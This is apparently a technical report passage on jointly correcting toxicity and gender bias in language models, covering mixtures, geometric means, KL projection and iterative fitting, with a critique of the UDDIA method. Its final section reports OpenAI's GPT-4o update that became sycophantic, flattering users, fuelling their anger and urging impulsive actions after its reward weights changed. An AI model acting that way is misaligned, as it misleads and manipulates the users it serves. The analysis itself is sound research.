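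The direction of the divergence matters because the two directions handle zero probabilities differently. $\mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, q)$ is infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to a text that $p_i$ can produce, so the mixture must be able to produce every text that any component can. $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_i)$ is infinite if $q$ can produce a text to which $p_i$ gives zero probability, so the geometric mean can produce only texts that every component can. Razafindralambo and colleagues compare the mixture to a logical OR and the product to a logical AND. If one model gives a text a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.0001, the even mixture gives it about 0.005 and the geometric mean gives it 0.001 before normalising. If the second model gave it zero, the geometric mean would be zero too.

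For safety this is mostly an advantage, since one component can rule out an insult that all the others allow. But a component can also rule out text wrongly. If a toxicity model assigns very low probability to African-American English, as the classifiers in the study by Xu and colleagues would encourage, the product will rarely generate that dialect, even if every other component generates it fluently.

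The geometric mean is also what reward training produces. With one reward $r_1$, the optimal policy is the reference model tilted by that reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp(r_1/\beta)$, apart from normalisation. With two rewards and weights that sum to one,

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp\!\Big(\frac{w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2}{\beta}\Big) = \Big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1}{\beta}\Big)\Big]^{w_1} \Big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_2}{\beta}\Big)\Big]^{w_2}$$

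So the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted geometric mean of the best policies for each reward alone. Scalarisation therefore weakens each correction. In the example, the even geometric mean of the detoxified and balanced models is 14.0% toxic and 38.2% female-coded. The female-coded share falls below the original 40%, even though the balanced model was built to raise it, because detoxifying at half strength removes more female-coded text than balancing at half strength adds.

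Razafindralambo and colleagues prove a result that partly explains this. With equal weights, both the mixture and the geometric mean give every text a log-probability at least as high as the average of the components' log-probabilities. They present this as a guarantee of reliability, which it is when the text is a correct answer. But the bound also applies to toxic text, so neither kind of average can give an insult a probability below the geometric mean of the probabilities that the components give it.

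We can avoid the dilution by applying both corrections at full strength, multiplying the original probabilities by both sets of scaling factors and then normalising. Methods that add up changes in logits do roughly this. The resulting distribution is 5.8% toxic, close to the target, but still only 39.7% female-coded.

These formulas all apply to whole texts, but a language model writes one token at a time. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and looked for completions that were likely after both. Multiplying the next-token probabilities at each step favored "a great guy", because a word like "a" is a plausible start in both cases. Multiplying the probabilities of complete texts favored "Carl Sagan". Across 200 completions,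 GPT-2's probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is" had a correlation of 0.96 with the whole-text product and 0.09, not significantly different from zero, with the token-by-token version. This is a toy experiment on an old model, but the gap has a general cause, which is that normalizing at each step doesn't account for how likely the rest of the text is.

Sampling from the whole-text product is harder. Chan and colleagues extend many partial texts in parallel and periodically replace those with low weights by copies of better ones. An older method, *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022), starts from a complete draft and proposes changes to one token at a time. It accepts or rejects each change according to the text's total energy, the negative logarithm of its unnormalised probability. Multiplying distributions means adding their energies, so the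 total is a weighted sum of a fluency score from the language model BERT and the scores of attribute classifiers. The language model needs no new training, but generating a text takes many steps. The user also has to choose the weights, and cannot tell from the formula what share of toxic or female-coded text a given weight will produce.

### Projection

Projection starts from the shares. Let $a$ be the original model, and let each $\phi_i(x)$ be a feature of a text, for instance 1 if the text is toxic and 0 if not. Among all distributions with the required averages, choose the one closest to $a$:

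$$\min_p\; \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_p[\phi_i(x)] = \mu_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

The solution is again a tilted version of the original:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, a(x) \exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i(x)\Big)$$

To see why, suppose that some choice of the numbers $\lambda_i$, called multipliers, makes this $p$ satisfy the constraints, and let $c$ be any other distribution that satisfies them. Splitting $\log(c/a)$ into $\log(c/p) + \log(p/a)$ gives

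$$\mathrm{KL}(c \,\|\, a) = \mathrm{KL}(c \,\|\, p) + \sum_i \lambda_i \mu_i - \log Z$$

The last two terms depend only on the averages $\mu_i$, which are the same for $c$ and $p$. Putting $c = p$ shows that together they equal $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, a)$. Hence

$$\mathrm{KL}(c \,\|\, a) = \mathrm{KL}(c \,\|\, p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, a)$$

and every other candidate is further from the original than $p$ is. The equation resembles Pythagoras's theorem, with divergences in place of squared lengths.

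Tilting and projection thus produce the same family of distributions and differ in what the developer fixes. In reward training the developer sets the strengths and finds out afterwards how much toxicity remains. In projection the developer sets the shares and has to solve for the strengths. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, obtain them by maximising

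$$\sum_i \lambda_i \mu_i - \log \mathbb{E}_a\Big[\exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i(x)\Big)\Big]$$

This function is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. At its maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\lambda_i$ is zero, which means the average of $\phi_i$ equals $\mu_i$.

In the example, detoxifying alone needs a multiplier of −2.10 for toxicity and balancing alone needs 0.41 for female-coded text. Meeting both targets together takes −2.41 and 0.85. Both are larger in size than before, since each correction also has to undo the side effect of the other. This is why the two corrections missed the targets when each was fitted separately, even at full strength:

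| Target distribution | Toxic | Female-coded |
|---|---|---|
| Even mixture of the two corrected models | 19.2% | 40.2% |
| Even geometric mean of the two | 14.0% | 38.2% |
| Both separate corrections at full strength | 5.8% | 39.7% |
| Projection onto both constraints | 5.0% | 50.0% |

Projection treats the target as an exact value. If the target is 5% toxic text, projection would raise a model's rate from 2% to 5%. Developers normally want "at most 5%", and this report covers methods for such limits later.

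### Training a model towards the target

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) brought projection to language models. It distinguishes pointwise constraints, which every text must meet, from distributional constraints, which only the output as a whole can meet. For example, requiring every text to be about sports is a pointwise constraint, while requiring half the texts to mention a woman is a distributional one. A reward for individual texts cannot directly express a distributional constraint. If each text that mentions a woman earns one point, the model gets the highest average reward by mentioning a woman in every text instead of half of them.

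Both kinds of constraint fit the same formula. A pointwise constraint requires an average of exactly 1, which the formula reaches as the multiplier goes to infinity. With pointwise constraints alone, the projection removes every text that breaks a rule and scales up the probabilities of the rest, leaving their relative probabilities unchanged.

The first of the method's two stages finds the multipliers. Khalifa and colleagues draw a large sample of texts from the original model, give each text a weight of $\exp(\sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i(x))$, and compute the weighted average of each feature. They then adjust the multipliers until these averages are close to the targets. They can reuse the same texts for each adjustment because changing $\lambda$ changes only the weights.

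The product of $a(x)$ and the exponential is called an energy-based model. It gives the relative probability of any two complete texts, but there is no direct way to sample from it, since the normalising constant is a sum over all possible texts. The second stage therefore trains an ordinary language model $\pi_\theta$ to imitate it. At each step:

1. Draw a text $x$ from a proposal model $q$, which is initially the original model.
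2. Calculate the weight $P(x)/q(x)$, where $P$ is the energy-based model.
3. Change $\pi_\theta$ to make $x$ more likely, in proportion to that weight.
4. From time to time, check whether $\pi_\theta$ is now closer to the target than $q$ is, and if so use it as the new proposal.

The last step matters when a required property is rare. If only one text in ten thousand has it, a fixed proposal wastes nearly all its samples.

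They tested the method on a GPT-2 model that writes biographies, only 7.4% of which were about women. The table shows what happened when they asked for 50% to be about women, alone or together with a requirement that every biography be about someone in one field.

| Required field | Women after training (target 50%) | Field before | Field after (target 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | – | – |
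| Sports | 31.9% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| Art | 36.6% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| Business | 37.7% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| Science | 28.8% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

Both shares rose substantially in every run, so the two corrections did not cancel out. But neither share reached its target in any run, and the gap was widest for science, the rarest field at the start. The same pattern appeared with four profession targets at once. Sports and business, which were meant to fall to 10%, ended at 11.9% and 10.2%, while science rose from 1.5% to only 20.1%, against a target of 40%.

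A little of the shortfall may arise in the first stage. The search for multipliers stops when the squared error is below 0.01, which allows a single share to be off by 10 percentage points. The rest must come from training. In a separate test, Khalifa and colleagues sampled a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and fine-tuned the model on most of them in the ordinary way. When the model best predicted unseen texts containing the word, only 56% of its own output contained it. Further training increased that share, but by then the model was memorising its examples. The network therefore had trouble representing even a projection that was simple to write down.

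Reward training can also miss its target distribution. When the reward is 1 for "very positive" texts and 0 for others, the optimal tilted policy multiplies the probability of every very positive text by the same factor, which preserves their variety. Yet a model trained on that objective, with the usual KL penalty, produced one sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism 4,418 times in 10,000 samples. The formula for the optimal policy cannot account for this repetition, so the optimisation must have failed to reach that policy.

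Smith and colleagues applied the approach to a model somewhat newer than GPT-2, Google's open chat model Gemma-2-9B. When its children's stories began with a lawyer, the lawyer was a woman in only 18% of cases. They set a target of equal numbers of male and female characters in each of several professions. One of their two methods estimates the multipliers first, much as Khalifa and colleagues do, and did slightly better than the older method at the same distance from the original model. The other skips the multipliers and penalises the squared gap between actual and desired averages. It left less than a third as much imbalance as the older method but moved the model further from the original. Of six professions left out of training, four became more balanced and two became less so, which shows that interference occurs even between versions of a single constraint.

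### One pass and repeated passes

Most developers correct one attribute and then correct the next in the resulting model, rather than solving for all the multipliers together. In the example, detoxifying first and then balancing gives exactly 50% female-coded text, but toxicity rises from 5% back to 6.7%. With the order reversed, toxicity ends at exactly 5%, but the female-coded share falls from 50% to 39.4%. The second result is much worse because detoxification is the larger change, and when it comes last, no later step corrects the imbalance it causes.

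The remedy is to go round again:

| Full cycles | Toxic share, detoxifying first | Female-coded share, balancing first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 39.4% |
| 2 | 5.04% | 49.7% |
| 3 | 5.001% | 49.99% |
| Target | 5% | 50% |

Both sequences converge to the same distribution, the projection onto both constraints: 0.041 toxic and female-coded, 0.009 toxic and male-coded, 0.459 non-toxic and female-coded, and 0.491 non-toxic and male-coded.

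Statisticians call this procedure iterative proportional fitting. The four types of text form a table with two rows (toxic or not) and two columns (female-coded or male-coded), and each correction rescales the rows or the columns to the required totals. Brossard and Leuridan (2016), in *Iterated proportional fitting procedure and infinite products of stochastic matrices*, trace the procedure to a 1937 method for estimating telephone traffic between exchanges and cite a 1975 theorem by Imre Csiszár on its convergence. If at least one distribution meets all the constraints without using any outcome that the original rules out, then repeatedly projecting onto each constraint in turn converges to the joint projection. The theorem covers any finite number of constraints on averages, as long as the number of possible outcomes is finite.

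Brossard and Leuridan also prove that the error shrinks at least geometrically when the constraints leave every possible cell of the table above zero. In the example, it falls by a factor of about 45 per cycle once the process has settled. *Exponential convergence of general iterative proportional fitting procedures* (2025) proves this kind of rate for a broader class of linear constraints.

If the constraints are incompatible, the process never settles. Suppose every female-coded text the model can write is toxic. Then the targets of 50% female-coded and 5% toxic text cannot both be met. Repeated correction would eventually alternate between two distributions, one with 5% toxic and 5% female-coded text, the other with 50% of each. Scores that keep swinging this way are evidence that the targets conflict and that more rounds will not help.

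Upper limits need more care than exact targets. Successive projections may miss the joint solution for convex constraints in general, which include inequalities such as upper limits. *An iterative procedure for general probability measures to obtain I-projections* (2006) describes this problem and gives a modified algorithm that finds the joint solution under reasonable assumptions.

The steps don't need to be repeated if the second one also enforces the first constraint. Khalifa and colleagues prove this by applying the Pythagorean equation three times. Projecting onto the first constraint and then onto both together gives the same distribution as projecting onto both from the start. In the example, the developer would detoxify, then look for the distribution closest to the detoxified one that is 50% female-coded and still 5% toxic. The loss in a single pass therefore comes from no longer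 enforcing the first target in the second step, not from using two steps.

This is consistent with the theorem of Wachi and colleagues that the order of correction makes no difference, because their theorem assumes fixed strengths. Tilting by one reward and then another multiplies the original distribution by two exponential factors, whose order does not matter. In the example, each step sets its strength to hit a target in the model it starts from. The detoxification step uses a multiplier of −2.10, which is right for the original model, but the correct value becomes −2.41 after balancing makes female-coded text more common. A stepwise method can match a joint one exactly if it is given the right strengths beforehand, but finding them generally means considering the constraints together.

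### Combinations that no constraint names

The joint solution meets both targets, but female-coded text is still far more likely to be toxic than male-coded text. The rates are 8.2% and 1.8%, a ratio of about 4.7, compared with 50% and 16.7% in the original model, a ratio of 3. Toxicity is much lower in both groups, and the gap has narrowed from 33 percentage points to about 6, but the relative disparity has grown.

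The formula for the projection makes this unavoidable. Write the four probabilities as $p_{TF}$, $p_{TM}$, $p_{NF}$ and $p_{NM}$, with $T$ for toxic, $N$ for non-toxic, $F$ for female-coded and $M$ for male-coded, and consider

$$\frac{p_{TF}\; p_{NM}}{p_{TM}\; p_{NF}}$$

This odds ratio measures how strongly toxicity and gender are linked, and equals 1 when they are independent. The projection multiplies every toxic entry by one factor and every female-coded entry by another. Each factor appears once in the odds ratio's numerator and once in its denominator, so it cancels. The odds ratio therefore stays at 5 after correction, whatever the factors are. As toxicity becomes rare, the ratio between the two groups' toxicity rates also approaches 5, which is why it rose from 3 to 4.7.

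To remove the link, the developer has to constrain it explicitly, for example by adding a third constraint that half of the toxic texts be female-coded. The solution then assigns probability 0.025 to each toxic type and 0.475 to each non-toxic type, so both groups have a toxicity rate of 5%. The KL divergence from the original model rises only from 0.286 to 0.300, so equal treatment would have required little further departure from that model in this case. A developer who checked only the overall toxicity and the overall gender balance would have had no reason to add the third constraint.

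Naming every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 45 pairs and 1,024 full combinations, many of them rare. In simulations with a simpler generative model, Smith and colleagues found that estimating the multipliers usually became impossible with more than 30 constraints, because no reweighting of the sampled outputs could meet all the targets. Their penalty method removed most of the error with as many as 1,000 constraints, but moved further from the original model than the exact projection would have. Both methods were less effective for rarer outcomes. When the goal was to halve an outcome's probability, they removed 80% to 90% of the error if it started at 1 in 100, but only about half if it started at 1 in 1,000.

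## The case for one joint rectification

Yang and colleagues make the most direct argument for joint treatment. Their method, UDDIA (unified detoxifying and debiasing with inference-time adaptive optimisation), corrects toxicity and social bias together as the model generates text. They argue that neither correction is enough by itself. A debiased GPT-2 is less toxic than the original but more toxic than a detoxified one, and detoxifying can widen the gaps between social groups, as Xu and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues had already found. They therefore combine both goals into a single quantity and minimise it.

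Correcting one attribute does not always harm another, since safety corrections mostly improved fairness in the models that Meng and colleagues trained. But a developer rarely knows beforehand whether the side effect will be good or bad, and a single objective that covered both attributes would be useful in either case.

### From mutual information to a mixture

The quantity that Yang and colleagues minimise is the mutual information between the text and an attribute. For one token $x$, ignoring the context for now, their loss is

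$$\mathcal{L}_t = \sum_x p_\theta(x) \sum_a p_\omega(a \mid x) \log \frac{p_\omega(a \mid x)}{p_0(a)}$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the model's probability for the token, and $p_\omega(a \mid x)$ is a classifier's estimate of how strongly the token indicates the attribute value $a$. The prior $p_0(a)$ is the share the developer wants each value to have, which is 0.5 for each of two gender values and close to zero for "toxic".

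The inner sum is a KL divergence that gives each token a penalty. If the classifier rates "doctor" 80% male, the word's penalty is 0.19 under an even prior, while a neutral word like "person" has no penalty. An insult that the classifier rates 90% toxic has a penalty of 3.8 when the prior for toxic text is 1%. The model lowers the loss by moving probability to tokens with lower penalties.

For toxicity, the prior matters more than the mutual information. A model that writes nothing but insults has zero mutual information between text and toxicity, since reading a text reveals nothing about an attribute that never varies. What rules out this solution is a second term hidden in the loss. If $p(a)$ is the actual share of each value in the model's output, then

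$$\mathcal{L}_t = I(x; a) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(a) \,\|\, p_0(a)\big)$$

The second term is large when most of the output is toxic and the prior for toxic text is small. Like the projection method's constraints on averages, it acts directly on the share of toxic text, but it penalises a wrong share instead of requiring an exact one.

Lemma 1 of the paper rewrites the objective for an attribute with two values as a weighted sum:

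$$\alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x \mid a{=}0) \,\|\, p_\theta(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x \mid a{=}1) \,\|\, p_\theta(x)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the prior for the first value. If the two conditional distributions stay fixed, the best $p_\theta$ is their mixture with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, by the identity for mixtures given earlier. With a weight near zero on toxic text, this mixture is the model's own non-toxic text, the same result as projection with a total ban.

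This is a sensible target for one attribute at a time, but the lemma and the loss describe different changes to the model. In the lemma, the text associated with each group is fixed and the model moves to the average, so "doctor" and "nurse" both remain common. In the loss, the classifier is fixed, and the model with the lowest loss avoids both words in favor of "person". The appendix shows that the weighted sum is only an upper bound on the mutual information, and that the gap is the divergence of the mixture from the model. Training can close that gap, but it cannot reduce the mutual information while the conditional distributions stay fixed. The bias disappears only if the model then uses the same mixture after every group's prompts.

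A word's meaning depends on what came before it, so Yang and colleagues add a term for the context $c$, meaning the prompt and the text written so far:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_x p_\theta(x \mid c)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\omega(a \mid x, c) \,\|\, p_\omega(a \mid x)\big)$$

This term penalises tokens that the classifier rates differently with and without the context, such as "kitchen" after "a woman belongs in the". They explain that it lowers a token's probability more if the token is toxic whatever the context, but a token rated the same either way contributes zero. The term also penalises tokens that the context makes harmless, such as "kill" in an instruction to kill a computer process.

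The term helped, whatever the reason. In a test on gender with the smallest GPT-2, removing it raised the overall global bias score from 2.13 to 3.06 and the local bias score from 8.79 to 14.59. Perplexity also rose slightly.

### Adding up the attributes

Theorem 1 is the step that makes the method joint. It states that if the attributes $a_1, \dots, a_K$ are independent of each other, the information that a token carries about all of them together is the sum of what it carries about each:

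$$I(x; a_1, \dots, a_K) = \sum_{k} I(x; a_k)$$

A developer could then calculate a separate loss for each attribute, add them up, and minimise the total.

The equation is false under that assumption. Toss two fair coins and let $x$ record whether they landed differently (the "exclusive or" of the two). Knowing $x$ gives no information about either coin alone, so both terms on the right are zero. But $x$ and the first coin together determine the second, so $x$ carries one bit of information about the pair. Language can produce similar cases. Suppose readers take an adjective as an insult when it describes a woman and as praise when it describes a man. The word alone may reveal neither the person's gender nor whether the sentence is hostile, but a reader who knows the word and one of these can infer the other.

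For two attributes, the correct relation is

$$I(x; a_1, a_2) = I(x; a_1) + I(x; a_2) + I(a_1; a_2 \mid x) - I(a_1; a_2)$$

Independence removes only the last term. For the separate losses to add up to the joint information, the third term, the dependence between the attributes once the text is known, must also be zero. The proof in the appendix omits it without comment. Since that term is never negative, when the attributes are independent the sum of separate losses can underestimate the joint information but not overestimate it. A low sum therefore doesn't guarantee that the text no longer reveals combinations of attributes, such as hostility aimed at one gender.

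Yang and colleagues do acknowledge that real attributes are dependent. They defend the assumption as an ideal (professions *should* be independent of gender) and derive a remedy for cases where it fails. The remedy adds the missing third term to the loss:

$$\sum_x p(x) \sum_{a_j} p(a_j \mid x)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(a_i \mid a_j, x) \,\|\, p(a_i \mid x)\big)$$

This would also repair the theorem for independent attributes. It needs one more classifier, which takes the text and the second attribute as input and predicts the first. The researchers never tested it because they considered the existing results satisfactory. They also treat the mutual information $I(a_1; a_2)$ as a constant that training cannot change. That would be right for a fact about the world, but the correction is partly meant to change the link between toxicity and gender in a model's output.

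The theorem's second half extends the mixture interpretation to several attributes, but the resulting mixture is a poor target. In the four-type example, with equal weight on the two attributes, half of the mixture is the model's non-toxic text, of which 28.6% is female-coded. The other half is gender-balanced text, of which 33.3% is toxic. The whole mixture is therefore 16.7% toxic and 39.3% female-coded, whereas the developer wanted 5% and 50%. Toxicity falls by less than half, and the gender balance is slightly worse than the original 40%.

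The algorithm never constructs this mixture, though. It minimises a sum of losses by changing the network, and the changed network could produce text that does well on both. The flaws in the theory are therefore a reason not to expect any guarantee from UDDIA, but they don't determine how well it works.

### Correcting text while the model writes it

UDDIA needs a signal for each attribute that it can compute at every token. No suitable classifier existed for gender, so Yang and colleagues built a simple one from lists of male and female words. For each list, they took the words' embeddings (the numerical vectors that represent tokens) and extracted the main direction along which they vary. A token counts as more male or more female according to the angle between its embedding and each direction. To rate a token in context, they average the embeddings of the whole text so far. Averaging ignores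 word order, so "the man helped the nurse" and "the nurse helped the man" get the same rating.

For toxicity, they reused the classifier from PPLM and replaced the mutual-information loss with PPLM's loss, the negative logarithm of the classifier's output. They argue that the two losses push the network in compatible directions, but the argument depends on conditions on the classifier's output and the gradients, which they assume and don't measure. The joint version then adds the gender loss with a weight of 0.05. They chose this weight by tuning and didn't derive it from Theorem 1, so in practice the unified objective is a weighted sum of two different losses.

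The network adjusts only its bias terms. In each layer, a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then adds a list of constants, and these constants are the bias terms (the name has nothing to do with social bias). There are few of them compared with the weights, so the corrected model keeps most of its original machinery. In the joint version with GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, the procedure is:

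1. The model reads the prompt and the text so far and proposes a next token.
2. UDDIA uses the Hellinger distance to compare the model's next-token distribution with a typical distribution for each gender. If one gender's is closer than the other's by more than a set threshold, it includes the gender loss.
3. It includes the toxicity loss at every token.
4. A single gradient step changes the bias terms in the top 18 layers so as to reduce the total loss.
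5. The adjusted model chooses the token, and the bias terms go back to their original values before the next one.
6. When the text is complete, UDDIA calculates its perplexity under the original model. If the perplexity is above a limit, UDDIA discards the text and writes it again while adjusting three layers fewer.

The last step, which the paper calls "redo", repeats until a text passes the limit or there are no layers left to adjust, in which case UDDIA returns the most fluent attempt. (The main text and the pseudo-code describe the threshold in step 2 as part of the joint version, but the appendix on settings says that the joint version follows the schedule for detoxifying, which has no such threshold.)

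Redo accounts for most of UDDIA's fluency. In a test of the detoxifying version on 1,000 prompts, redo lowered average perplexity from 47.1 to 22.4 and barely changed the toxicity probability (4.0% to 4.3%). Perplexity is a weak measure of success here, because redo selects texts for low perplexity under one GPT-2 model and the evaluation scores them with a larger GPT-2. The competing methods did not select texts this way. Human raters did find the detoxified text almost as fluent as the original (3.77 against 3.86 out of 5), but there are no published human ratings for the joint version.

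Debiasing also causes errors that are visible in the samples but not in the perplexity scores. After "The man worked as", the debiasing version continued with "a waitress at a bar" and then called the person "she". It described another man as a pregnant woman. The mutual-information objective cannot distinguish a stereotype from the ordinary information that a sentence about a man will use "he".

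### Two corrections against one

For the joint experiment, Yang and colleagues took 175 prompts containing a gender word from a collection of sentence openings known to elicit toxic text. They paired each prompt with a copy with the gender word swapped, and GPT-2 Large wrote 25 continuations of every prompt. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The toxicity gap and the regard gap measure differences between the paired prompts, and the overall bias score combines these two gaps with the gap in perplexity.

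The paper's 2022 and 2023 versions give the same toxicity figures but very different scores for overall bias:

| Method | Toxicity probability | Toxicity gap (2023) | Regard gap (2023) | Overall bias (2023) | Overall bias (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 71.4% | 20.6 | 0.81 | 12.32 | 2.03 |
| UDDIA, debiasing only | 40.0% | 30.9 | 0.56 | 17.95 | 2.68 |
| UDDIA, detoxifying only | 28.3% | 24.6 | 1.14 | 14.31 | 1.23 |
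| UDDIA, joint | 10.0% | 15.4 | 0.24 | 9.07 | 0.45 |
| Trigger | 40.9% | 24.6 | 0.25 | 14.53 | 0.38 |

Trigger is an older debiasing method that searches for a string of tokens which, placed before the prompt, evens out regard between groups.

The drop in toxicity is the strongest result. Adding the gender loss to the detoxifier cut the toxicity probability from 28.3% to 10.0%. The 175 prompts came from the same set of 1,000 used to tune the detoxifier's settings, which might have made the result look better than it is, but the effect also appeared on 10,000 other non-toxic prompts. On those, the probability was 52.0% for the original model, 18.9% with detoxifying only and 6.5% with both losses. DExperts, a strong detoxifier that steers towards a model trained on clean comments and away from one trained on toxic comments, reached 12.8%.

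It's less clear why this happened. Most of the 10,000 prompts probably have nothing to do with gender, since only 175 of the 1,000 prompts in the first set contained a gender word. Gendered words may often occur near insults, so that avoiding one also avoids the other. Or the second loss may have made the total correction stronger. The experiment didn't include a detoxifier with a larger step size or one with an unrelated second loss, either of which would have helped to separate these explanations.

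The bias results differ between the 2022 and 2023 versions. In the 2022 version, detoxifying alone reduced overall bias from 2.03 to 1.23, which contradicts the claim that motivated the method, and Trigger did slightly better than the joint method. In the 2023 version, detoxifying alone increased bias, and the joint method had the least. Only the 2023 regard gap closely fits the original argument. It widened with detoxifying, narrowed with debiasing and was smallest with both, although Trigger's was almost the same. But regard hardly affects the overall bias score, which squares the three gaps before averaging them and so depends almost entirely on the largest, the toxicity gap.

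The likely reason for the change is the way of calculating gaps. One can average each group first and compare the averages, or compare the prompts pair by pair and average the differences. As the paper's appendix points out, the second figure is never smaller than the first. A further experiment, on 2,019 pairs of texts in Standard American English and African-American English, shows that the 2023 version used the second method there:

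| Method | Toxicity probability, Standard American English | Toxicity probability, African-American English | Difference | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 73.5% | 83.9% | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| DExperts | 18.2% | 29.8% | 11.6 | 28.2 |
| UDDIA, detoxifying only | 21.1% | 33.1% | 12.0 | 31.8 |
| UDDIA, joint | 10.2% | 23.9% | 13.7 | 23.0 |

The published gaps are at least about twice the differences between the group averages, so they must come from comparing pairs. On that measure, the joint version's gap is about the same as the original model's. But the joint version has the largest difference between dialect averages in the table, with speakers of African-American English more than twice as likely to get a toxic continuation.

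Pairwise gaps also mix bias with chance. Each prompt counts as toxic or not, so the two prompts in a pair either agree or disagree. Assuming the same calculation for gender, the joint version produced toxic text for 35 of the 350 prompts, and in 27 cases the paired prompt did not. If a random 10% of prompts had produced toxic text, 18% of pairs would have disagreed, compared with the actual 15.4%. For the original model, where most prompts were toxic, chance would have produced 41% disagreement, and the actual figure was 20.6%. So the joint version's gap is smaller largely because it produced less toxic text. The larger gap after debiasing alone may partly reflect a toxicity rate closer to one half, where disagreement by chance is most common.

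The dialect experiment also reversed the ranking. Overall bias was 29.04 for the original model, 18.95 with the detoxifying loss alone and 19.68 with both losses. Adding the debiasing loss made the text less toxic but raised perplexity on African-American English prompts from 28.2 to 47.0, which widened a gap between groups. The race classifier may be one cause. It relies on first names and surnames, and Yang and colleagues describe it as a weak signal. In their tests on race alone, Trigger beat UDDIA on most measures of global bias.

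Another test raises doubts about how lightly the method intervenes. On ordinary Wikipedia text, where redo cannot operate because the model isn't generating anything, GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 22.8 and the joint version had 1,580. DExperts did far worse, at over 45,000, but both corrected distributions are far from the original. The detoxifying version had the same perplexity as the joint one to two decimal places. Either the gender loss had no effect on those texts, or the two figures come from the same run.

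### The missing sequential comparison

None of these experiments applied the two corrections in sequence. They compared the joint version with the original model and with methods that each targeted one attribute. The joint version's success is evidence that the two corrections can work together and that a model needs both, but debiasing a model first and then detoxifying it would also apply both. The experiments cannot show whether joint or sequential correction works better.

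Inside UDDIA itself, the difference might well be small. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the two losses, $\theta$ the bias terms and $\eta$ the step size. A step on the first loss followed by a step on the second gives

$$\theta - \eta \nabla L_1(\theta) - \eta \nabla L_2\big(\theta - \eta \nabla L_1(\theta)\big) \approx \theta - \eta \nabla (L_1 + L_2)(\theta) + \eta^2\, \nabla^2 L_2(\theta)\, \nabla L_1(\theta)$$

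The first two terms on the right are the joint step. The remaining term shrinks with the square of the step size, so with small steps, alternating between the losses at each token would produce nearly the same text as the joint step. A large difference is more likely when the first correction finishes before the second begins, as when a developer retrains a model for fairness and later trains it for safety. UDDIA provides no evidence about that case because it resets the network after every token.

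### Larger models

Yang and colleagues already saw signs that UDDIA might not scale. It reduced gender bias in every size of GPT-2 they tried, but by less in the larger ones, and they left open whether it would work on a model as large as GPT-3.

*LIDAO* (2024), a study of how to debias with as little intervention as possible, later used UDDIA as a baseline on three models with between 0.7 and 7 billion parameters. Its results for OPT, a family of open models from Meta, are below. Bias is the gap between groups in each property, multiplied by 100.

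| Method | Regard bias | Perplexity | Sentiment bias | Perplexity | Toxicity bias | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OPT | 11.58 | 10.91 | 0.98 | 10.93 | 0.78 | 10.93 |
| UDDIA | 1.98 | 39.90 | 4.88 | 38.69 | 1.69 | 20.67 |
| Best *LIDAO* variant | 1.16 | 22.25 | 0.06 | 20.21 | 0.00 | 18.69 |

UDDIA removed most of the regard bias, but it nearly quadrupled perplexity and increased bias in sentiment and toxicity from low levels. Average toxicity fell only from 0.19 to 0.16, the same drop as with the best variant of the new method. The comparison has no detoxification-only arm, so it tests UDDIA as a debiasing method but doesn't test the benefit of joint treatment.

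*LIDAO* attributes the loss of fluency to constraints that apply all the time. A method that always removes gender information, or always steers towards positive wording, also changes sentences that were never unfair. UDDIA's threshold was meant to avoid this for gender, but UDDIA still applies its toxicity loss at every token.

Other work on newer models covers only part of the question. *BiasFilter* (2025) uses a trained reward model to correct social bias during generation in many model families, including some available only through an API. Its training data do not cover toxicity, but the paper lists a combined dataset for both as future work. The survey *AI Awareness* (2025) describes a much simpler joint treatment, in which prompts tell a model to consider how different people would see its answer. According to the survey, these perspective-taking prompts significantly reduce both toxicity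 and bias without extensive retraining. If a single instruction can reduce both, the two goals may conflict less in models that follow instructions than they did in GPT-2.

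## The case for joint training with limits instead of weights

Yang and colleagues tuned a weight for UDDIA's debiasing loss, but that weight does not correspond to any particular level of toxicity or bias. Other supporters of joint training prefer to set the level directly, such as a maximum average harmfulness, and let the training procedure find the weight.

A weight that works can also stop working when other parts of the training change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

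OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering reply two points higher. If the two weights sum to one, training favors the candid reply until user feedback has a third of the total weight, and the flattering reply after that. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

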